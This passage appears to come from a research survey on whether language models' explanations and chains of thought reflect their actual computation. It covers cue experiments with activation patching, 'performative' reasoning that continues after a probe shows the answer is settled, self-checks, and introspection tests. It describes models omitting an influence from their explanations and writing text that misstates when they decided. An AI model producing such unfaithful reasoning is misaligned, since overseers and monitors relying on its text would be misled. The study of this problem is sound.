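Without the subtraction, the cue would seem to account for all 52.5 points. Models sometimes pick the named option without the cue, partly because they often favour options near the top of the list. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) makes the same subtraction to measure how much training weakens such biases. Training against one bias, a suggested answer, lowered the average effect of others from 43 to 27 per cent. This kind of training reduces a cue's influence, whereas cue experiments usually test whether the model discloses it.

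The cue had a much larger effect on the three main models than on Llama-3.2-1B, which was added to the study late. It raised the rate of the named wrong answer by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 for Qwen3-8B and 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B, from baselines that Eftekharizadeh puts near 22 per cent. All four models are small, at 1 to 8 billion parameters, and date from 2024 and 2025.

To obtain the explanations, Eftekharizadeh showed the model the question with its cue, followed by the answer X and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The model then continued for up to 48 tokens. Eftekharizadeh switched off the Qwen3 models' chain of thought so that they would give only an explanation after the fact.

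Explanations credited the expert for only 1.75 per cent of questions with Qwen3-1.7B, 0.43 per cent with Llama-3.2-3B and 1.37 per cent with Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen3-8B reached 6.43 per cent, but it mentioned the expert far more often on questions where it had resisted the cue (16.7 per cent) than where it had followed it (3.1 per cent). The prompt always gave X as the answer, so when the model had resisted the cue, it had to justify a choice it had not made. Many of these mentions therefore express disagreement with the expert.

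Eftekharizadeh checked these rates by reading every explanation that a word search had flagged and screening the rest with much broader searches. The word search had missed only eight genuine mentions among all 8,464 explanations, and seven of those explanations reached the 48-token limit just before the word for the expert. Longer explanations might have mentioned the expert somewhat more often.

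### Two accounts of the silence

The flip rates show that the cue affected the answers, but the explanations hardly ever mention this effect. One possible reason is that the model wrote its explanations without using the cue. Given only the question and its answer, it wrote a plausible reason for choosing that answer, as it might have done for somebody else's. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain themselves this way.

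The other account is that the cue shaped the explanation without being named in it. For example, the expert's opinion might have changed which argument the model gave first or how confidently it wrote. The explanation would omit the cue under either account, so reading more explanations cannot show which is right.

Looking inside the model does not easily settle the matter, because information can be present in a computation without being used. The cue was present here, since the expert's sentence was still in the prompt when the model wrote its explanation.

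Eftekharizadeh therefore sets a stricter test, which compares the original cue with one that names a different wrong option, X′. If the explanation depends on the cue, editing the activations to represent X′ instead of X should shift the explanation towards what the model would write if the expert had named X′. This shift should also be larger than the one produced by a similar edit that carries no information about which option the expert named.

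Explanations are too coarse to register small shifts, so Eftekharizadeh measured the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation. The scale compares each edit with a real change to the prompt:

effect of an edit = shift towards X′ caused by the edit / shift towards X′ caused by changing the cue

An effect of 1 means the edit did as much as rewriting the expert's sentence, and 0 means it did nothing in that direction. The answer under discussion was always X, so the edits could change only the explanation.

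### Attribution

Attribution is a way to find which parts of a network produce an effect. A researcher disables or replaces components one at a time and ranks them by how much each change alters the effect. Even if a few components account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation, they do not necessarily carry the cue.

The method does work on answers. In an earlier pilot with a more explicit cue and 35 questions, the top 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components accounted for 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. For the explanation, the ratio was 2.42, which looks almost as good.

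Some components matter for writing any fluent sentence, so disabling them changes the explanation whether or not they carry the cue. When the cue's own effect is weak, they can dominate the ranking. Eftekharizadeh therefore compared the top-ranked components with a matched control set, and required the advantage over this set to be at least twofold on fresh questions and the effect to be at least twice its own spread. The advantage was only 1.85-fold and the effect was 0.57 times its spread, so the apparent concentration was too weak to interpret.

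A further check showed that attribution can be fragile. When Eftekharizadeh scored the pathway behind the answer over the whole text instead of at one position, its advantage fell from 2.85 to 1.28, although the pathway was known to exist. One randomly chosen component reproduced 104 per cent of the effect.

### Transport between passes

Transport is a form of activation patching in which the researcher copies activations from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that produces the explanation. If the explanation changes, the copied activations may have carried information about the cue.

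On 40 questions, activations copied from a run in which the expert named X produced a shift of 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. That would be a substantial result if it depended on the cue. But activations from a run in which the expert named X′ produced a shift of 0.189. Eftekharizadeh separates what the two copies have in common from what depends on the cue:

shared part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.192

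cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Only the cue-specific part is evidence of transport, and it was close to zero. The shared part turned out to be an artefact of the two prompts not lining up word for word. Activations from the expert's sentence had been inserted at unrelated words, where almost any activations from another prompt would have disturbed the explanation.

Eftekharizadeh repeated the test, replacing the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length, which kept the positions aligned. The cue-specific part was again indistinguishable from zero, though the margin of error allows for a real effect about 2 per cent as large as that of changing the cue. In another control, the expert recommended a nonexistent option Z. This produced a shared effect about ten times as large as the neutral sentence had, but again there was no sign that the effect depended on which cue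 the copied activations carried. A researcher who reported only that the explanation changed could have mistaken this shared effect for a strong result.

### Recoverability

The most specific test looks for a direction in the activations that represents which option the expert named. A single direction cannot do this, because the cue can name up to seven options. Eftekharizadeh instead estimated a separate vector, β, for each option. When the cue changes from X to X′ on a given question, the activations should then change by roughly

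d ≈ β(X′) − β(X)

Rescaling this difference to length 1 gives the direction v for that pair of options. To check the estimates, Eftekharizadeh predicted the changes on questions that had played no part in the fitting:

R² = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared sizes of the actual changes)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction of no change. The scores were between 0.94 and 0.97, so the activations clearly encoded the expert's choice.

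That record is unsurprising, since it was easiest to read in the second and third layers, where activations still closely reflect the words of the prompt. It was also about equally clear in Llama-3.2-3B (R² of about 0.95) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 0.94), although the cue moved the first model's answers by 63.8 points and the second's by 29.7.

Two edits tested whether the explanation used this record. One erased the part of the activations h that lay along the direction:

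h − (h · v)v

The other edit replaced that part with the value it takes when the expert names X′. Both edits changed activations at the last token before the answer, and the model could use the edited activations through attention when it began to explain.

Any edit might have some effect, so Eftekharizadeh repeated the procedure with two kinds of control direction. One was random, but drawn to resemble the typical pattern of the model's activations. The other was fitted in the same way as the cue direction, on the same data but with the option labels scrambled. It still reflected how activations change when a cue changes, but no longer linked those changes to the right options. The cue direction passed only if its effect was clearly different from zero, the control reproduced reliably less than half of that effect, and the control's effect was small in absolute terms.

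| Model | R² | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | Detectable but negligible; failed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | Scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect; failed |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.0006 | 0.0005 | Passed on replacing only |

Llama-3.2-3B showed the largest effect, but it was only 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue. The direction that produced it had an R² of 0.95 and had a larger effect than the random directions in all three repetitions. A researcher who used only random directions as the control could have reported that the model used the cue in its explanation.

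Most of the effect did not require the right option labels. Across three repetitions, the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the real direction's effect. In the repetition with the lowest share, the effects were 0.0017 and 0.0028. Edits along the two directions were about the same size, so edit size does not explain why the effects were similar. Scrambling is an imperfect control because it also changes which options occur together in the fitted data, so Eftekharizadeh calls it a stress test.

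### The result that passed

Eftekharizadeh ran the same procedure on Llama-3.2-1B after the other three models. Replacing the cue information had an effect of 0.0005. This time the controls reproduced little of that effect, at 16 to 23 per cent for scrambled directions and 1 to 4 per cent for random ones. The result met the standard in all three repetitions.

However, the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones. Even when a direction has length 1, the size of an edit depends on how much of the activations lies along it. A bigger edit can have a bigger effect whatever it represents. If effects grew in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled edit as large as the cue edit would reproduce roughly half of the cue edit's effect, which is about the limit for passing. Eftekharizadeh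 did not rescale the results and kept both the pass and the imbalance on record.

Another weakness in the comparison affects every model in the study. The answer under discussion was always X, so an expert who names X agrees with it and an expert who names X′ contradicts it. An explanation may change because the expert disagrees, regardless of which option the expert named. The experiment did not keep the edits equal in size or the agreement constant, though a future one could do both.

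A single favourable result needs checking on new data. In the same model, erasing the cue information had a positive effect of 0.0018 on a small set of questions used to finalise the design. On the questions reserved for the final test, the estimated effect was −0.0006, indistinguishable from zero.

### "Not established"

For the three main models, no measure that looked like evidence of use held up against its control. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the cue in explanations is "not established", but does not claim that it is absent. Each edit tested one place in the network and one form in which the cue might be represented, so these tests would have missed a cue that acted through several positions at once, through attention patterns, or in a form that a single direction cannot capture.

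The written text does not settle the question either. The edits left it almost entirely unchanged. For Qwen3-1.7B, the score comparing explanations before and after an edit was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases. An edit's effect appears in the text only if the edit is strong enough to change at least one word. Eftekharizadeh chose not to keep strengthening the edits until the text changed, because searching for a strength that worked would have undermined the test. The cue was also artificial, a single sentence at a known place in the prompt. A bias that a model acquired in training may have no such location, which would make it even harder to tell whether an explanation draws on it.

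## Reasoning text written after the answer is settled

Cue experiments test whether a model's text reveals what influenced its answer, but the text can also mislead readers about when the model reached that answer. A reasoning model that writes "let me consider the options" implies that it has not yet decided. If its activations already determine which option it will give, that implication is false.

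In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning text *performative* when the model is already strongly confident in its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still working the answer out. The term describes a mismatch between the text and the model's activations and does not imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from two four-option multiple-choice tests. The first, MMLU-Redux, is a corrected version of a broad knowledge test covering 57 subjects. The second, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

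### Three readings of the same text

At successive points in each chain of thought, the researchers predicted the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, in three ways.

The first was a probe on the activations up to that point. An ordinary probe, which reads one token at a time, matched DeepSeek-R1's final answer on MMLU 31.9 per cent of the time, close to chance. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which weights and combines the activations from all positions so far. It matched the final answer 88.0 per cent of the time, averaged over the whole chain of thought.

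The second, *forced answering*, cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers inserted the end-of-reasoning marker, followed by the opening of an answer, then read the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only the question and the text so far. It was told to infer which option the model would choose, without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet indicate one.

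Forced answering shows that the model can answer at a given point, but the model may work out the answer only when asked. The probe reads activations that already exist, but a powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself. To rule this out, the researchers trained a probe on random labels, and it scored near chance. This is weak reassurance, because even a powerful probe trained on random labels would score near chance on new questions. The similar results from forced answering and the probe matter more, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

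### Easier and harder questions

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor began far behind and then caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and generally improved together. The researchers summarised this with a *performativity rate*, averaged over the chain of thought:

rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

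They computed the same rate for forced answering.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means that the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rose at the same pace, which can happen even if the probe stays 20 points ahead throughout. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate on the harder questions was still about half the rate on the easier ones. The monitor was instructed to prefer "N/A" to a premature guess, which probably widened the early gap on MMLU too.

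The researchers attribute the difference between the tests to what the questions require. Most MMLU questions require recall, which a model may complete before it writes anything. A GPQA-Diamond question usually takes several steps. The model may need to write down one result before it can compute the next, so there may be no answer to decode until it has written out the earlier steps.

The researchers repeated the analysis on four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. This further tests the explanation, because the same MMLU questions are harder for smaller models. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The gap between probe and monitor was also narrower in the smaller models, particularly early on.

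Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model continues writing after settling on an answer because training mainly rewards correct final answers. Relevant, accurate text tends to help produce those answers, but the reward does little to encourage brevity or announcing an early conclusion.

### Two chains of thought

One MMLU question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was above 90 per cent before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in B did not change during any of these reviews, and the model's final answer was B.

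Another MMLU question asked what a print command written in Python 2 style would output in Python 3. The probe initially predicted option B, which follows Python 2's rules, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as the model reviewed the options. At step 38, the model turned to the differences between the two versions. It then corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Stopping the model when the probe's confidence reached 90 per cent would have given an answer that the model later abandoned.

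### Expressions of doubt

The Python example suggests that a remark like "wait, that's wrong" can accompany a real change. To see how often it does, the researchers had Gemini label every step in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation.

In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. These responses contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 0.053 in the consistently high-confidence responses and 0.096 in the others.

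According to the paper's abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The counts support a weaker claim, since doubt was about half as common in the confident responses. Question difficulty could also explain the difference. A model that wrote "wait" more often on questions that looked hard would produce the same pattern, even if the word never depended on a change in its answer.

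To test whether doubt appears when the model's answer changes, the researchers looked for expressions of doubt in the ten steps after the probe's confidence in its leading option had shifted by 20 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS-120B showed yet another pattern. The results also changed considerably when the length of the window or the size of the shift was changed. Doubt in the text is therefore some evidence that the model is unsure about a question, but it does not reliably show when the model's answer changes.

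### Whether self-checks change the result

Models often write "let me check" after they have already produced a candidate answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the answers before and after such checks for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90 per cent of the passages between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer.

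The text after the first candidate answer accounted for 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models rechecked more on easier problems, where rechecking was less useful.

When a model checks its work and keeps its answer, the check may have been empty, or it may have been a real check of correct work. The rubric in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classes both as failures to repair an error, because it is based only on the check's outcome. To distinguish them, a researcher has to introduce a mistake and see whether the check affects the answer.

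Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, included such a test in their measure of how much each written step matters. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked for the answer immediately afterwards, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well:

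score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose altering a check has no effect when the earlier work is sound, but changes the probability by 0.40 when that work contains errors. The check scores 0.20, the average of the two effects, whereas testing only the intact text would have given it a score of 0.

Even so, many steps had almost no effect. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did over 30 per cent of the much larger Kimi-K2.6's. Some of these steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer.

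Steering could sometimes get the model to use a correct check it had ignored. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction from the difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then shifted the model's activations along it at the ignored checks. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51 per cent of the cases where the model had ignored a correct check.

Spontaneous shifts in strategy do not seem to help much either. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million chains of thought from Qwen and Llama models. About 6.3 per cent contained a shift of the "wait, let's re-evaluate" kind, and these were typically less accurate than the rest. Harder problems may cause both the shifts and the errors, so this does not prove that reconsidering lowers accuracy. But when the researchers prompted the models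 to reconsider uncertain answers, accuracy on one mathematics test rose by 8.41 points.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) intervenes more directly by blocking "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and similar words during generation, and reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance. But blocking a word does not necessarily prevent the check that would have followed it. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suppresses "wait" only when the model gives it a low probability, and finds that other words can still introduce a check when one is needed.

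### Whether an early answer is final

A probe that predicts a model's final answer early may be detecting a decision, or only a leaning that the model usually keeps. Dalton raises this objection to *Reasoning Theater* and proposes a stricter standard, under which a model has committed to a correct answer only if it gives that answer when asked at the current point and at every later point tested. In Dalton's arithmetic problems, commitment by this standard usually came only near the end of the reasoning.

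Boppana and colleagues partly address the objection, because forced answering also recovered many MMLU answers early. But good average accuracy at each point does not show that any particular answer stayed the same. A probe might also pick up the answer the model is about to write next, which may not be its final one. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tries to separate the signal for the next answer from the signal for the final one.

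Other studies find that models also settle on answers early in different tasks. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search function. The predictions were highly accurate before the first word of reasoning, became less accurate early in the text, and recovered by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80 per cent of the time, so the model may have actually changed its decision in some of the remaining cases.

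Steering along the direction for calling a tool changed the decision in up to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model explained that it could not play music when unsteered, but reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100 when steered. Because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, the result does not show that the state before the first word was enough to settle the decision.

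Removing the later text tests more directly whether the answer depends on it. Boppana and colleagues simulated stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was confident enough, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a confidence threshold of 95 per cent preserved 97 per cent of the original accuracy and cut the number of tokens by 68 per cent. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, a threshold of 80 per cent also preserved 97 per cent of the accuracy and halved the number of tokens. On average, much of the later text made little difference to accuracy on either benchmark.

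Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The answer often became stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and stopping there shortened the text by up to 55 per cent with negligible loss. But Zhao and colleagues found that later steps were on average more likely to affect the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models built up their answers to school mathematics problems gradually, and that the correct answer was rarely available after the first step.

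Altering the later text tests whether it could still change the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced steps written after their measure of the answer had settled. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, a change indistinguishable from zero, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. But they had selected steps during which the measure barely moved, which explains some of this stability. The replacements also did not have to argue for a different answer.

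A model that can answer a question without its reasoning may still change its answer when given reasoning that leads to a different one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes-or-no questions, including whether a statement about history contained an anachronism. On the anachronism questions, probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that led to the wrong answer changed more than half of the anachronism answers in every model.

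The same test would show how settled DeepSeek-R1's answer about the New World Order was. A researcher could replace its second review of the options with one that favoured option C and see whether it still answered B. To test a self-check, the researcher would plant an error before it and compare the answers with and without the check. Such experiments can mislead, according to *The Last Word Often Wins*, because a model that reads a finished chain of thought tends to copy the answer stated there without retracing the steps. If the edited text still contained the old answer, the model might repeat it, and the altered steps would look unimportant even if the model had needed them to reach that answer.

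## Models that estimate their own temperature and decision weights

Models also make true statements about themselves. A true statement might come from the model's training data, from text it has just written, from general knowledge about language models, or from the state it describes. Researchers can tell these sources apart most easily by using quantities they set themselves, such as the sampling temperature and the weights a model gives to different considerations when it makes a choice.

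### Sampling temperature

At each step, a model gives every token a score, and the software turns these scores into probabilities before it picks a token. The *sampling temperature*, T, is a setting in that conversion:

p(token) = exp(score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

Suppose only three words could come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
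|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7 per cent | 11.7 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| 1.0 | 66.5 per cent | 24.5 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| 1.5 | 56.3 per cent | 28.9 per cent | 14.8 per cent |

Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be picked, so the text becomes less predictable. The software applies the setting after the network has computed its scores, so the temperature does not affect the activations in that forward pass. In later passes, the model has only indirect evidence of the temperature, from the tokens the software picked.

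Comșa and Shanahan used temperature as a contrast to the model's false claim about reading its elephant poem aloud. People have no sampling temperature, so a model cannot describe its own by imitating human accounts of introspection. It also cannot have learned the value in training, because the user sets it for each conversation.

They ran Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2. When they asked the model to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature. When they told it that it had such a setting, the model running at 0.5 correctly answered "relatively low" and cited the consistency of its recent responses, although it had not given any earlier responses. At 1.5, the same prompt produced a rambling reply with no estimate.

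In the prompt that worked, Comșa and Shanahan asked the model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan offered these replies as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

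### Two definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan require only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes, so the temperature estimate qualifies. The temperature setting shaped the elephant sentence, and the model reached its verdict by reasoning about that sentence's style. The model's account of writing the poem does not qualify, even in its more plausible parts. The model did use an AABB rhyme scheme, and the rhymes in the opening lines probably helped cause the later ones, but Comșa and Shanahan doubt that this is why it wrote that it "chose" the scheme.

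The best argument for such an undemanding definition is that human introspection may work the same way. According to one family of philosophical theories, people understand their own minds with the same skills they use to understand other people's, for example by interpreting what they have just done. If so, a definition that required direct access would exclude much of what people call introspection. The model could also interpret its own behavior in a hidden chain of thought, for example by drafting several answers to a question, checking how far they agree, and basing its reported confidence on that agreement. Such a report would be accurate and have a clear causal history.

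Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person reads it and says they have a fever. Their report is accurate, and the fever caused it, but hardly anyone would call it introspection.

They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is open to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Slower hardware does not put the third party at a disadvantage, because only the amount of computation matters. A model that writes a sentence and judges its style fails the test, because anyone could prompt the model for a sentence and judge it with no more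 computation. The model still fails if the sentence is hidden in a chain of thought. A model that could read its temperature from some internal configuration would pass if an outsider needed a probe that used more computation to get the same information.

Their best argument is practical. People want models to introspect because the models might report things that nobody else can easily find out, so a self-report adds nothing if an outside evaluator with the same text does equally well.

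Song and colleagues' definition makes introspection depend partly on other people's tools. If someone invented a probe that needed less computation, a model could stop introspecting even though the model itself hadn't changed. They concede that a shortcut for reading a single neuron would meet the definition, though few people would call that introspection. They suggest excluding such low-level states.

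*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that the lightweight definition's plausibility depends on spelling out the causal process it requires. The details matter because the mood ratings collected by Martorell and Bianchi meet the causal requirement, yet most were not specific to the state being rated.

### Testing the temperature reports

Song and colleagues suspected that the models were judging how creative a sentence was and would answer the same way at any temperature. The original Gemini models were no longer available, so in June 2025 the team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 runs per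 model.

All four models nearly always answered HIGH when the prompt asked for a crazy sentence and LOW when it asked for a factual one. Three of them also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The instruction influenced the answers much more than the temperature did.

A second experiment tested for privileged access. A model could in principle have an advantage over other models in estimating its own temperature. In the three-word example above, the third word is about nine times as likely at a temperature of 1.5 as at 0.5. A model that could compare the words it had written with the scores it gave them might notice too many unlikely choices, while a different model would have to rely on its own scores, which would not be the same.

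Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They compared the judgments of the model that had just written each sentence with those of the same model in a fresh conversation and those of the other three models. None of these judgments were more accurate than chance, and the model that had written the sentence was no more accurate than the other models.

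This is weak evidence against privileged access, because the test is unlikely to reveal an advantage if none of the judges can tell the temperature from one short sentence. The comparison was also uneven, because the writer judged at the temperature being tested, which makes its reasoning erratic at the high end, while the other judges ran at 0. The results are stronger evidence against the original examples by Comșa and Shanahan's own standards, since a verdict based on the word "crazy" is right only when it happens to match the temperature.

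### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues (2024) had already compared models with outside observers on predicting behaviour rather than temperature. They *fine-tuned* a finished model (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) to predict properties of its own replies, such as which kind of option it would choose. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than an outside model did. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks.

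A model could gain this advantage through *self-simulation*, working out internally what it would reply and then reading off the property in question. Singh and colleagues accept that this is privileged access, since an outsider cannot recover the simulated reply from the prompt. But it requires no internal representation of the model's own thinking, so it does not meet the last of Lindsey's four criteria. An investigator also learns from it only what the model would answer, not why.

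Another difficulty is that a model may predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by three of the four researchers behind the temperature experiments, controlled for how similar two models' internal predictions were. The researchers asked models to judge sentences and checked whether each model's judgements matched its own probabilities better than those of an equally similar model. Similarity largely explained the models' apparent advantage in predicting themselves.

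Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Training made both models better at predicting their own behaviour, but a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour when they received an abstract description of it, and 0.19 when they saw a record of their past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. Models were also no better at predicting their own behaviour from their own record than from another model's, so the useful information was in the record.

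### Introspect-Bench

Evidence in favour of privileged access comes from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. Their test suite, Introspect-Bench, contains 796 items and covers about ten models, none of which received any training for it. They forbade chains of thought in the predictions so that the models could not write out a reply and inspect it. The four tasks were:

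- predicting the word at a given position in the model's own answer;
- predicting how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length;
- identifying which of several similar questions had produced a given answer;
- writing ten clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of the model then had to guess.

No model was best on every task. Llama 3.3 70B led on predicting words, with 60.4 per cent correct, and Grok 4.1 Fast led on identifying questions, with 60.7 per cent. Every model scored above 90 per cent on the clue task, so it barely separates them. Across the suite, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

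The outside models in this comparison had learned nothing about the model they were predicting, unlike those in Binder and colleagues' test. The advantage may therefore be due to the outside models' lack of information, or to the similarity problem. In the clue task, two copies of a model share the same word associations, so one can understand the other's clues even if neither represents anything about itself.

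The dilemma task is the most interesting, because the model has to predict a conclusion it has not yet reasoned its way to. Naphade and colleagues first averaged the probabilities that a model gave to options A and B over ten chains of thought. They compared this average, p, with the model's immediate answer and with its prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning. To measure the distance from p to another pair of probabilities, q, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

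KL(p‖q) = p(A) · ln(p(A) / q(A)) + p(B) · ln(p(B) / q(B))

A value of 0 means the two pairs are identical. On average, GPT-5.2's prediction was much closer to its reasoned conclusion than its immediate answer was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour before it reasons.

Asking a model to predict its reasoned answer could also succeed just by making it more cautious, if reasoning tends to make its answers less extreme. Suppose a model's immediate answer gives A a probability of 90 per cent, and reasoning lowers this to 60 per cent. The divergence for the immediate answer is about 0.31. A model that answered "50–50" to every dilemma would have a divergence of only 0.02 here, even with no knowledge of itself. Comparing the model's predictions with a fixed answer of 50–50, or with another model's predictions, would help to distinguish self-knowledge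 from caution.

They also found that Qwen3-32B spread its attention more widely over the prompt when it predicted its reasoned answer. Copying this attention pattern into the run that produced the immediate answer accounted for 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two answers. This does not show that the changed computation represents the model's future reasoning, since reading the dilemma carefully might also spread attention more widely.

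### Reporting random decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked about the reasons behind choices instead of the choices themselves. They first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini new preferences. Each model learned to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo or Thor buying a refrigerator. The two options always differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

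score = w₁ · a₁ + w₂ · a₂ + … + w₅ · a₅

where a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. Suppose Macbeth gave ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and the other attributes were equal. With attributes scaled from 0 to 1, a condo with values of 0.5 and 0.9 would score 40 − 36 = 4. One with values of 0.3 and 0.1 would score 24 − 4 = 20, so Macbeth would choose the smaller condo with the lower ceiling.

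The models saw 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in all, but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had them make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained those choices. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to consider similar choices but report only how heavily they weighted each attribute, repeating the question ten times per character and averaging the replies.

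Common sense would not help the models report their weights, because the weights were random and Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models also could not infer the weights from choices they had just written, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation. Training might still have left some ordinary preferences in place, which a model could guess. The researchers therefore put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the new preferences.

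| Reports compared with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| New preferences: original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| New preferences: after learning to choose | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences: after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences: before practice at reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
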